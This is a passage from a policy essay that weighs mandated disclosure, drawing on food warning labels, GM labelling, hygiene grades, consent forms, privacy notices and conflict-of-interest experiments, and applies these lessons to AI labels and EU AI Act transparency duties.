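An older meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2018), found larger effects. It combined 60 studies and found that labels reduced energy intake by 6.6% and total fat intake by 10.6%. But the studies covered many kinds of label, and some combined labels with other measures, so the Cochrane figure is a better guide to the effect of putting only a number on a menu.

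A blunt warning seems to change what people buy more than a number does. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity* uses estimates from another meta-analysis, in which warning labels cut the energy people bought in packaged food by 12.9% and traffic-light labels by 6.5%.

### Warnings that told shoppers something new

In 2016, Chile became the first country to require warnings on the front of all packaged food high in sugar, calories, salt or saturated fat. The first limits for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams.

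Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied the cereal purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers in Chile. They also asked 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no warning labels at the time, to guess how much sugar and how many calories each cereal contained. Some cereals that people believed were low in both received a warning label, and demand for these fell by 40% relative to unlabelled cereals. Demand for cereals that people already knew were unhealthy fell only slightly and soon recovered.

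A follow-up study, *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025), found a similar contrast between types of product. People's guesses about the sugar in soft drinks had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amounts, but for calories in cereal the correlation was only 0.23. Sales of labelled soft drinks fell by about 10% relative to unlabelled ones, compared with 26% for cereals. Shoppers who ignore a sugar warning on a cola are therefore not necessarily undervaluing it, because they probably already knew about the sugar.

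### Changed recipes

Labels can also cause a supply-side response, in which producers change a product because they must disclose something about it. Chilean cereal makers reduced the concentration of sugar in their cereals by 11.5% and of calories by 2.8%, and many ended up just below the limits.

Barahona, Otero and Otero built a model of the cereal market and let one thing change at a time to separate the contributions of shoppers and producers. They measured the benefit to consumers in dollars, counting health, taste and price.

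| What the model allows to change | Benefit per customer per year |
|---|---|
| Shoppers' choices | $0.27 |
| Shoppers' choices and prices | $0.25 |
| Shoppers' choices, prices and recipes | $0.46 |

Shoppers' choices alone would have cut sugar intake from cereal by 6.8% and calorie intake by 0.6%. New recipes then added 21 cents to the benefit, nearly half the total, even though they raised cereal prices. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that the reformulated cereals taste the same and that their sweeteners are harmless.

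The new recipes also made a missing warning less informative, much as a missing AI label misleads people when a platform labels only some of its fakes. As more cereals moved to just below the sugar limit, the average unlabelled cereal became more sugary. This cancelled out the health benefit of using less sugar in the reformulated cereals, so the extra health gain came from calories instead.

The best limit also depends on whether it is meant to inform shoppers or change products. In a simplified version of the model, the best limit is 16.5 grams of sugar per 100 grams if producers don't react. If they do, it is 8.5 grams, because the lower limit pushes them to remove more sugar. The benefit to consumers is then 20% larger.

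The follow-up study found that, across all food categories, sugar per dollar spent fell by 9% and calories by 6%. Both shoppers and producers contributed. Producers reformulated nearly all the yogurts that had been above the sugar limit, but fewer than 10% of the cookies, because sugar gives a cookie its bulk and cheap sweeteners can't replace it. The warnings appeared nationwide, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The same law also restricted advertising to children and sales in schools, which may explain some of the drop.

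Shangguan and colleagues also found that labelling led manufacturers to reduce the sodium in their products by 8.9% and artificial trans fat by 64.3%, although these estimates come from only four and three studies respectively. In the United States, manufacturers had to list trans fat from January 2006, and *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children* reports that they then removed much of it from packaged food. But trans fat also attracted lawsuits and local bans in those years, so labelling was not the only cause.

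Mandatory labels probably change recipes more than voluntary ones. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a systematic review, points out that under a voluntary scheme companies can label only the products that are already healthy or easy to improve.

### How many shoppers have to care

A producer may change a recipe even if most customers ignore the label. Suppose a cereal earns a profit margin of $m$ on each box and a healthier recipe costs an extra $c$, both as shares of the price. If a warning would cost the producer a share $x$ of its sales, and the price stays the same, changing the recipe pays when

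$$m-c>m(1-x),\quad\text{or}\quad x>\frac{c}{m}$$

In the Chilean study, the typical margin was 46% of the price, and reformulating raised costs by about 4.4% of the price. A producer should therefore change the recipe if the warning would otherwise cut sales by more than about 10%. This figure is rough because costs and margins vary between cereals, but it is far below the 40% drop in sales of cereals that people had wrongly thought healthy.

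The remaining 90% of customers then get a healthier cereal without reading the label. Researchers who counted only the label's readers would miss this benefit. An AI disclosure that hardly anyone opens could also benefit people who never read it, if enough people would leave a company because of what it revealed.

### The chain from label to producer

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe disclosure as a cycle. An organisation publishes information, and people notice it, understand it and change what they choose. The organisation notices these new choices and improves what it does. Fung, Graham and Weil argue that disclosure works when the information becomes "embedded" in the everyday decisions of both sides. People therefore need it when they are choosing, in a form they can use, and they need an alternative to choose. The organisation must be able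 to detect their response and have a reason to act on it.

Restaurant hygiene grades are a favourite example of disclosure. In November 1997, a local television station in Los Angeles exposed filthy restaurant kitchens. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), the county passed an ordinance the next month that made restaurants display an A, B or C from health inspectors. Inspections had existed for years, but only about a quarter of restaurants had reached the standard for an A. Customers would now see the grade before going in. "Consumers don't have to work to acquire this information," Phillip Leslie said in a UCLA news item.

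Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that after restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards, inspection scores rose, sales became more sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not fully explain the health improvement, so the restaurants themselves seemed to have become cleaner.

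Later research discredited the evidence that the grades improved health. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the 20% drop in hospital admissions with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so admissions in Los Angeles were due to fall anyway. Other southern counties that had not changed their grading showed the same drop.

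Ho's critique does not show that diners ignored the grades or that restaurants failed to respond. But without an improvement in health, higher inspection scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens. Scores can also rise because restaurants prepare for inspections or inspectors mark more generously. An AI developer could similarly improve its score on a published test without making its system better for the people who use it.

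### A label about process

Sugar and hygiene labels describe properties that can harm people. A label on genetically modified (GM) food is a process label, like a notice that AI wrote an article. It describes how the food was made, and most scientists think GM food is safe to eat.

The main worry about GM labels was that they would frighten people for no reason. Cass Sunstein argued that they "may well mislead and alarm consumers", who would suspect that the government had found something wrong. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk quotes this in *Sunstein on GMO Labeling* (2013) and adds that he and Anne Rozan had made nearly the same argument in 2008. On this view, a mandatory label tells people how the food was made and also suggests that this matters, because the law requires the label. The Cato Institute's *There Is No Consumer Right to Know* (2016) claims that groups sought mandatory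 labels because they wanted to stigmatise GM food.

In July 2016, Vermont became the only US state to enforce a GM labelling law, which required plain wording such as "produced with genetic engineering". A federal law replaced it within weeks, but many labelled packages stayed on the shelves for months. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) compared 7,871 survey responses from before and after labelling began. Vermonters rated their opposition to GM food from 1 to 5, and people in the rest of the country rated their concern about it as a health hazard.

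| Survey | Average opposition in Vermont | Average concern elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| *Labels appear* | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

The surveys measured opposition in Vermont and concern elsewhere, but this difference matters less than it might seem because the comparison is between changes over time. Opposition in Vermont fell by 0.28 points relative to concern elsewhere. The paper's headline figure, a 19% fall in opposition, or 0.59 points, comes from a model that allows Vermont and the rest of the country to follow separate trends. But opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels appeared, so this estimate in effect rests on the assumption that it would have kept rising. By March 2017, average opposition in Vermont and average concern elsewhere were both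 almost exactly where they had been three years earlier.

The surveys are therefore good evidence that the labels didn't cause lasting alarm, but much weaker evidence that they reassured anyone. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give people a sense of control, but they couldn't test this. Lusk changed his mind about labels acting as a danger signal, calling the concern "likely misplaced" in Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018).

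### Whether wanting to know is enough

Even if a GM label alarms nobody, it may not be worth having. Polls consistently found that most Americans wanted one, but Sunstein has argued that this is not enough to justify a mandate. The government also has to ask what people would gain from the information and whether the gain exceeds the cost.

In *On Mandatory Labeling, with Special Reference to Genetically Modified Foods*, Sunstein describes four ways US agencies have assessed the benefits of mandatory labels, and finds serious problems with all of them. Some agencies say they can't put a number on the benefits. Others work out how large the benefits would have to be to cover the costs. For example, a rule that costs $100 million a year and reaches 100 million households breaks even if the label is worth a dollar a year to each. Agencies have also estimated results such as better health or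 money saved, or asked what people would pay for the information.

Willingness to pay can be a misleading measure of how much information is worth to people when they want it because of a mistaken belief. Someone who offers $20 a year for GM labels because they think GM food causes cancer is paying to avoid cancer. If the food is safe, the label won't lower their risk, and correcting the mistake would help them more.

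*Labeling GM Foods* (2016) reduces the popular case against labels to two premises, that GM food is generally safe and that labels would make people think otherwise. It replies by appealing to democracy and autonomy. The two premises justify having no label only if preventing a false belief matters more than letting people choose for their own reasons. Someone may avoid GM food on religious grounds or because they dislike the companies that sell the seeds, and proof that the food is safe addresses neither objection.

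Voluntary labels can satisfy many people who want to avoid GM food. American shoppers can buy organic, since the organic standard excludes GM ingredients, and everyone else can ignore the label. "Made without AI" labels could do the same for readers who care whether AI wrote their news. But these labels would be harder to verify than organic ones, which an inspector can check by visiting a farm and looking at its seed purchases.

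### Which AI disclosures resemble a sugar warning

Chile's sugar warnings had three advantages. Anyone with a laboratory could measure the sugar in a cereal, producers could get below the limit by changing the recipe, and legislators broadly agreed beforehand that too much sugar was harmful. Some kinds of AI disclosure share these advantages, but the most common kind does not.

| Disclosure | Is there a quantity to measure? | Can producers meet a threshold? | Is the harm agreed? |
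|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar warning | Yes, grams per 100 grams | Yes, by changing the recipe | Broadly |
| GM label | Partly, though some refined foods show no trace | Yes, by changing suppliers | No |
| Bias audit of hiring software | Yes, if the data are complete | Yes, a ratio of 0.8 by convention | Yes |
| Error rate of a scoring or diagnostic system | Yes, on an agreed test | Only if a regulator sets one | Yes |
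| AI-use label | Not reliably | Only by using less AI, or hiding it | No |
| Explanation of one decision | No | No | It depends on the decision |

Bias audits come closest to working like food labels. They produce a number with a customary threshold, and few people defend discrimination by sex or race. But in New York the rest of the cycle is missing, because job-seekers can hardly find the audits and often can't afford to turn down an employer. Employers might be better placed to respond as shoppers do. They choose between software vendors and could face lawsuits over biased tools, so a table of vendors' ratios might influence what they buy. A vendor could still improve its published ratio without getting more women to interview, much as a cereal maker can reduce sugar to just below the limit.

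Error rates also suit this kind of disclosure, but unlike the amount of sugar in a cereal, they depend on who is being judged. A credit model that is accurate for salaried workers may be poor at judging the self-employed. A regulator would have to choose whose cases go into the test, report the error rate separately for important groups, and keep the test cases secret so that developers couldn't tune their systems to them. A published limit on error rates could then push developers to improve their systems even if few customers read the figures.

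AI-use labels resemble GM labels because people disagree about whether the process they describe is harmful. They may also prompt producers to respond in ways that do no good. A cereal maker has to remove sugar to avoid a sugar warning, but a publisher who wants to avoid an AI label, and the loss of trust it often brings, may conceal the AI or replace a good automated translation with a worse human one. Labels that warn of deceptive content are closer to sugar warnings because they concern a harm, though someone has to judge whether each post is deceptive.

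The Vermont results give some reason to hope that AI labels would reduce trust less once people saw them everywhere. However, Kolodinsky and Lusk measured attitudes to a technology, while most experiments on the trust penalty measure trust in the person who used it. Researchers could repeat the Vermont comparison wherever one jurisdiction requires AI labels before its neighbours do, and ask people about both AI and those who use it.

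Food labelling has no close equivalent to explanations of individual decisions. A letter refusing a loan concerns one borrower, who can't use it to compare lenders. A lender can keep its error rate below a set threshold, but it can't meet a similar threshold for giving good reasons. Other customers' choices also can't correct a mistake in the borrower's file.

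## What consent forms and privacy notices show

A notice that AI will read a patient's scan or screen a job application is more like a consent form than a food label, which helps shoppers compare products. A consent form tells one person what is about to happen to her and asks her to agree. Medical researchers have used consent forms for decades, and websites show terms and privacy notices to almost everyone, so there is plenty of evidence on how much people take in.

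### What trial participants understand

People who join a clinical trial have unusually good reasons to pay attention, since the treatment may harm them. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies that tested what participants, or the parents of child participants, had understood.

| Part of the consent | Share who understood it |
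|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Placebo (a dummy treatment) | 53.3% |
| Randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% |

Some of these figures are probably too high. Participants did worse on several items when they had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list, and only 54.9% could name at least one risk.

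People can misunderstand even a correct explanation. In *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* (2023), one patient recalled hearing that a computer would assign treatments at random, but still believed that staff would enter details of the illness and "the computer will say this will be more appropriate". People who learn that an algorithm handled their case could easily also assume it considered their circumstances.

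Tam and colleagues found no improvement in understanding over 30 years. They suggest that trials may have become harder to explain, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or understanding may have reached its limit. Their data may also have been too sparse to detect a change. *The reality of informed consent*, a newer review by Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), also concludes that patients' understanding is limited. According to *Informed consent* (2025), the same review found that doctors commonly overestimate how much their patients understand, and that some patients overestimate their own understanding. A doctor can therefore learn little from a signature about whether to explain something again.

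Tam and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which improved consent forms and longer conversations each significantly increased understanding, while multimedia presentations did not. The meta-analysis appears to be a 2013 review by Adam Nishimura and colleagues, which put the gain at about 1.7 standard deviations for improved forms and 0.5 for extended discussions. The figure for forms is suspiciously large, and the improved forms differed in layout and wording as well as length, so the review doesn't show that cutting a form in half would work better than talking to the patient.

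Speech and writing may also suit different kinds of information. In *Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent (PAC–VC)* (2023), patients scored 71 out of 100 on side effects after spoken consent and 33 after written consent. Scores on the purpose of the study were higher after written consent, at 67 compared with 42. The pattern of scores suggests very small groups, so these differences may be due to chance.

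### Terms that hardly anyone opens

Unlike trial participants, people online mostly have no one to talk to about the document, and very few open it. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement.

In an earlier version of the study, Bakos and colleagues (2009) recorded 120,545 visits to software retailers. Visitors opened a licence in 55 of them. Half of those visitors spent 29 seconds or less on it, enough to read perhaps 6% of an average licence. People were somewhat more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, which suggests that they look when they have more reason for suspicion. But even for free software, the rate was only 0.14%.

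*The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2014) reports that one company tested whether users read its licence by offering $1,000 in the text to anybody who read that far. It took four months for a user to claim the money.

Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms included giving up their first-born child as payment and sharing data with employers and the National Security Agency. Around three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened the documents typically spent about a minute on text that takes at least 15 minutes to read. Nearly everyone agreed to the terms, and 98% didn't mention these clauses when asked for concerns. Some may have noticed the clause about children and known that no court would enforce it, but the one about employers was believable.

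Simplifying privacy notices did not inform people better or change what they did in tests by Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), reported in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*. They tried recommended formats, as well as warning boxes that highlighted the practices people would least expect. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the two researchers circulated a draft before collecting any data. Ben-Shahar was already a well-known critic of disclosure, and they worried that readers would otherwise distrust results that matched the researchers' own expectations.

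Other tests have been less discouraging. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to policy, reviewed the evidence for its business guide *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019). The guide lists shorter terms, simpler language and summary tables as techniques with mixed evidence. Simplification probably works better when people already want to know something, as trial patients do, than when they want to get past the notice.

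### Whether a few readers protect everyone else

Low reading rates might not matter if a few careful customers are enough to make companies offer good terms. *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (Schwartz and Wilde, 1979) argues that regulators should look at whether a market is competitive, not whether the typical customer is informed. If enough customers compare terms, and sellers can't tell them apart from the others, competition for the informed customers gives everyone good terms. Lawyers and economists call this the informed-minority argument.

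The number of readers needed to make a company offer better terms depends on what those terms cost. If copying the software costs nothing, better terms are profitable when the share of customers who read the terms and refuse bad ones exceeds the added cost as a share of the price. Bakos and colleagues estimated that cost from the price of a year's technical support, one of the more valuable things a licence can promise. They put it at roughly 20% of the product's price, so about 20% of customers would have to read the terms. They observed about 0.1% doing so. For a program costing $64, the median in their sample, that many readers could give the company reason to spend about 6 cents per sale on better terms, but a year of support would cost nearly $13.

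The cost estimate is rough, but it would have to be about 200 times too high for the argument to hold in this market. The calculation rules out only protection by ordinary customers who read licences themselves, so it doesn't prove that software licences are unfair. Bakos and colleagues point out that companies may also worry about their reputation, and that a single journalist who reads a licence can inform thousands of people who don't.

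Schwartz later changed his view of the individual reader. In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, he and Ian Ayres call the duty to read an unworkable ideal. They propose that companies find out what customers expect, and that courts enforce unexpected, unfavourable terms only if they appear in a standard warning box. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's results suggest that many people would ignore the box. But a company would still have to learn which of its terms surprise people, and could not enforce the unfavourable ones it left out of the box.

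The informed-minority argument is even weaker for explanations of AI decisions. A software company usually gives all its customers the same licence, but when a borrower spots a mistake and complains, the lender can correct her file and leave the system unchanged for everyone else. Her complaint helps other borrowers only if the lender has to look for the same mistake in their files.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

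The disclosures described so far at worst achieve nothing, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest, such as a commission, can leave people worse off than saying nothing.

Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment, which used 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students estimated what each jar was worth after seeing it for ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accuracy. Others examined the jars closely and advised the estimators. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate estimates and others for high ones, and told only some of the estimators about this conflict of interest.

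| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per jar | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their figures by another $4. Cain gives two likely reasons: advisers may exaggerate to make up for the scepticism they expect, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who "has been warned". Estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more after disclosure, and they had no way of knowing how much to subtract.

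The harm to estimators is less certain than the change in advice. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the estimates after disclosure averaged almost exactly that, but they varied so much that the typical error grew. Students also tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. The fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

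Cain and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which 261 people priced four local houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394. Sunita Sah repeated the house experiment and again found more biased advice after disclosure. Her results alone showed little or no effect on the people receiving the advice, but when she combined the two studies, she found that these people were financially worse off after disclosure.

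Some experiments have found that disclosure makes advice more honest. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments mostly made it obvious when an adviser was lying. In real life, a doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug, and the patient can't tell sincere bias from good advice. The objection is fair for experiments in which the client learns the right answer and can punish a liar automatically, but it applies less well where advisers can give up the conflict altogether.

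Sah and Loewenstein tested that case in *Nothing to Declare* (2014). Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while clients saw only a corner of it. When advisers couldn't avoid being paid for high estimates, disclosure raised their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. When they could choose to be paid for accuracy instead, 63% accepted the conflict of interest if it would stay secret, but only 33% did if they had to disclose it. When advisers had that choice, clients earned $1.73 on average with disclosure and $0.71 without. Most advisers who turned down the conflict gave ethical reasons.

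The effect may be weaker when more money is involved. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research on a US federal law that made drug companies' payments to doctors public. Average payments hardly changed, and companies paid larger sums to fewer doctors.

The same distinction between avoidable and unavoidable conflicts may matter for AI products. A company whose shopping assistant earns commission on what it recommends might drop the commission if it had to disclose it. But a company can't respond to a required warning that "AI can make mistakes" by removing the problem, since every system makes some. The warning might even make developers more comfortable releasing an unreliable product, though none of these experiments tested developers.

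### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider drew on failures like these in their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know* to argue that mandated disclosure fails as a method, and not just because particular notices are badly written. For disclosure to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it usefully, and the public has to notice it, read it, understand it and apply it to an unfamiliar decision. If each of these six difficult steps succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed together about 12% of the time.

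Each new notice also leaves people less time to read the others. A software licence takes about eight minutes to read, so someone who accepted ten such documents a week would spend more than an hour reading them. Each mandate can look reasonable by itself even when people couldn't possibly read all the notices required. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that simplifying the notices doesn't solve this, because the decisions themselves are complicated and a simple notice has to leave out things that matter.

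They argue that disclosure is politically popular because it costs the government almost nothing, offends few people and looks like action, so it can take the place of rules that would work better. Ben-Shahar (2017) made the same argument to a US congressional hearing on algorithms, advising members who wanted to protect consumers' data to look beyond the "popular but unsuccessful repertoire of disclosure and transparency".

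The argument against mandated disclosure is strong for privacy notices and software licences, but it goes too far if applied to every mandate. Chile's food warnings required little effort from shoppers, and they changed both what people bought and how manufacturers made their products. Consent forms can also be defended on grounds that don't depend on patients reading them closely.

Consent protects a right to refuse, and a patient who understands nothing about randomisation can still say no. Freedom to withdraw was the best-understood item in Tam's meta-analysis. *Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* argues that research in obstetric emergencies may be ethical without full understanding. But a right to refuse is worth less to someone who is afraid to use it. Tam and colleagues suggest that some patients in poorer countries, where fewer people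 understood this right, may not withdraw because they fear their doctor's disapproval.

Another reply is that writing a consent form makes researchers more careful, because they have to list the risks and justify exposing people to them before recruiting anyone. Sah and Loewenstein's study of advisers is good evidence that having to disclose something can change conduct beforehand, whatever the reader does with the disclosure. However, people can also satisfy a mandate by copying the wording from the last form without thinking about the present case.

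Patients who sign a consent form without reading it still have some protection, because an ethics committee has read it and can demand changes or stop the trial before it starts. In a British project to improve trial leaflets, *Co-design of resources to support researchers* (2026), members of the public dropped the unfamiliar term "ethics committee" but kept the reassurance that experts review every trial to protect participants. That reassurance may be more useful to many patients than a page about side effects.

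Ben-Shahar and Schneider could accept all this and still object that the committee protects the patient, and would do so just as well if she never received a form. (Schneider also attacked the committees in a separate book.) The objection holds for hidden dangers in a trial's design, which a committee is better placed to find. But a committee can't decide for the patient whether six extra hospital visits are worth it. The form still has to tell her about those visits, which are much easier to understand than a placebo.

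### Refusal, review and blame

AI notices look like consent forms but often lack the arrangements that make consent forms useful.

| Document | Can the person refuse? | Does anyone independent review it first? | Does it ask for agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent form for a trial | Yes, and usually still get ordinary treatment | Yes, an ethics committee | Yes |
| Software licence | Only by going without the software | Usually not | Yes |
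| Notice that AI will screen job applications | Often only by not applying | Usually not | Not explicitly, but applying may look like agreement |
| Warning that a chatbot makes mistakes | Yes, by not using it | Usually not | Not explicitly, but using it may look like agreement |
| Explanation of a refused loan | No, the decision has already happened | Usually not, though a regulator may check later | No |

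New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to tell applicants how to request a different selection process, but it doesn't require them to offer one. An applicant who reads the notice carefully may learn only that she can accept the software or look for another job. If a hospital lets patients ask for a human to read their scans, patients can act on its notice, even if few do.

Medicine's system of review is easier to copy. A committee or regulator could examine a hiring system and its notice together before an employer uses either. Reviewing the notice alone would achieve much less, because an ethics committee's power comes from being able to change the trial as well as the leaflet.

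AI disclosure is riskiest where it resembles a software licence, because people can be blamed for what they agreed to. Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, a legal scholar, found that most people see consent to unread standard terms as less meaningful than consent to negotiated ones, but would hold consumers to both. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, ran four studies of consumers deceived by a seller. Fine print that contradicted the seller's promises harmed even people who had signed without reading it, because when they discovered the deception, they tended to assume that the contract bound them and were less inclined to complain.

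A chatbot's warning that it can make mistakes could have the same effect. Someone who follows its bad medical advice may remember the warning and blame herself, and other people may blame her too, although she couldn't tell from the warning which answer was wrong. American research rules address this danger by forbidding consent forms from making participants give up their legal rights. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to AI notices, so that informing people about a system doesn't reduce a company's responsibility for what the system does.

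## Public demand, rights or institutional need as the ground for a mandate

Lawmakers already require many AI notices. Whether they were right to do so depends partly on their reasons, because a law meant to meet public demand needs different evidence from one meant to protect a right or help a regulator do its work. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains duties of all three kinds. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses one in its work.

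### Who has to tell whom

| Who receives the information | What they receive | Law | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who meet a chatbot, a deepfake or some AI-written news | Notice that it is AI | AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Software that checks files | A machine-readable mark in AI output | AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| Internet users in China | Visible notices and hidden marks | China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 |
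| Deployers, such as banks | Instructions that state accuracy and limits | AI Act, Article 13 | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| People subject to a high-risk system in the EU | Notice that the system helped to decide | AI Act, Article 26 | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| The same people | An explanation on request | Data protection law, and AI Act, Article 86 | 2018, and probably December 2027 |
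| Refused borrowers in the United States | The main reasons, or an offer to supply them | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | 1970s |
| Regulators in the EU | A technical file | AI Act, Article 11 | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |

The labelling rules are the ones most people will notice. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to label the text if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, so a newspaper can avoid the label by having an editor check each article.

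The EU delayed only the requirement for a machine-readable mark, and only for systems already on the market, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, a law firm's summary. The summary also notes that someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional purpose isn't a deployer. A teenager who posts a deepfake for fun therefore has no duty to label it, and Article 50 places no duty on the platform that shows it. China's measures require platforms to check uploads for hidden marks and add a visible notice. If the mark is missing but the file shows other signs of AI, the platform must label it as suspected AI content.

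The European Commission says the EU rules should "foster trust and integrity in the information ecosystem". In most experiments, labels lower trust in whatever is labelled, so any gain in trust would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from people being less afraid of deception.

The duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026 too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly. A lender could keep an old scoring system for years without meeting the new duties, but would lose the exemption if it substantially improved the system. Systems intended for public authorities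 have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have been postponed until December 2027. The postponement doesn't mention the right, but it's doubtful that anyone can use it until those rules apply.

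In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to give reasons when they deny credit. Telling an applicant only that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but for years lawyers disagreed about what that meant. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

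In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that CK had not received enough information. The agency disclosed nothing more, yet Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty. CK went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges that earned the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers.

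The CJEU did not adopt that list. It held that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation", but that the explanation must be short and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. It suggested that the agency might only need to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

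The explanation given to CK, "equal weighting", was short and intelligible but seemed to be untrue. CK had grounds to suspect this only because the good score contradicted the refusal. Most false explanations would fit the outcome better, giving applicants less reason to doubt them. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", but an ordinary applicant can't check whether she has received one, so the value of her right depends on how well an authority or court can check for her.

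Companies can't easily avoid the GDPR by splitting the work between them. In 2023, the CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when dealing with a customer, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The AI Act's right also covers decisions a human makes based on a high-risk system's output, but it applies only where no other EU law already grants the right. An opinion piece from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc questions how much the AI Act's right adds, but concludes that it can still be useful.

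### Because people want it

The simplest case for a mandate is that people want to know about AI, so companies should have to tell them. This assumes that the demand is real and that it is enough to justify a law. Polls support the first assumption, but pollsters rarely mention the drawbacks of disclosure. They could ask people who favour labels on AI content whether they would still want them if the labels also made people doubt true stories. Some would, and their answer would be much better evidence of demand.

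Public demand is a reasonable basis for requiring a notice that is inexpensive and harmless, even without proof that it will make anyone richer or healthier. But people who honestly disclose their AI use lose trust, and partial labelling can make unlabelled fakes more convincing. Because of these harms, majority support in a poll isn't enough to justify requiring AI labels. People may also want a label because they expect it to do something it can't, such as show whether a picture is misleading.

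Disclosure can be valuable even when few people want it or read it. Chan's bidding experiment showed that people can want an explanation less when it has become more useful, and Chilean cereal buyers benefited from information they never read. Some critics of disclosure argue that because people ignore these notices, the notices must be worthless and the law should drop them. Facebook users do hardly ever open AI labels, but that doesn't show that the labels have no value.

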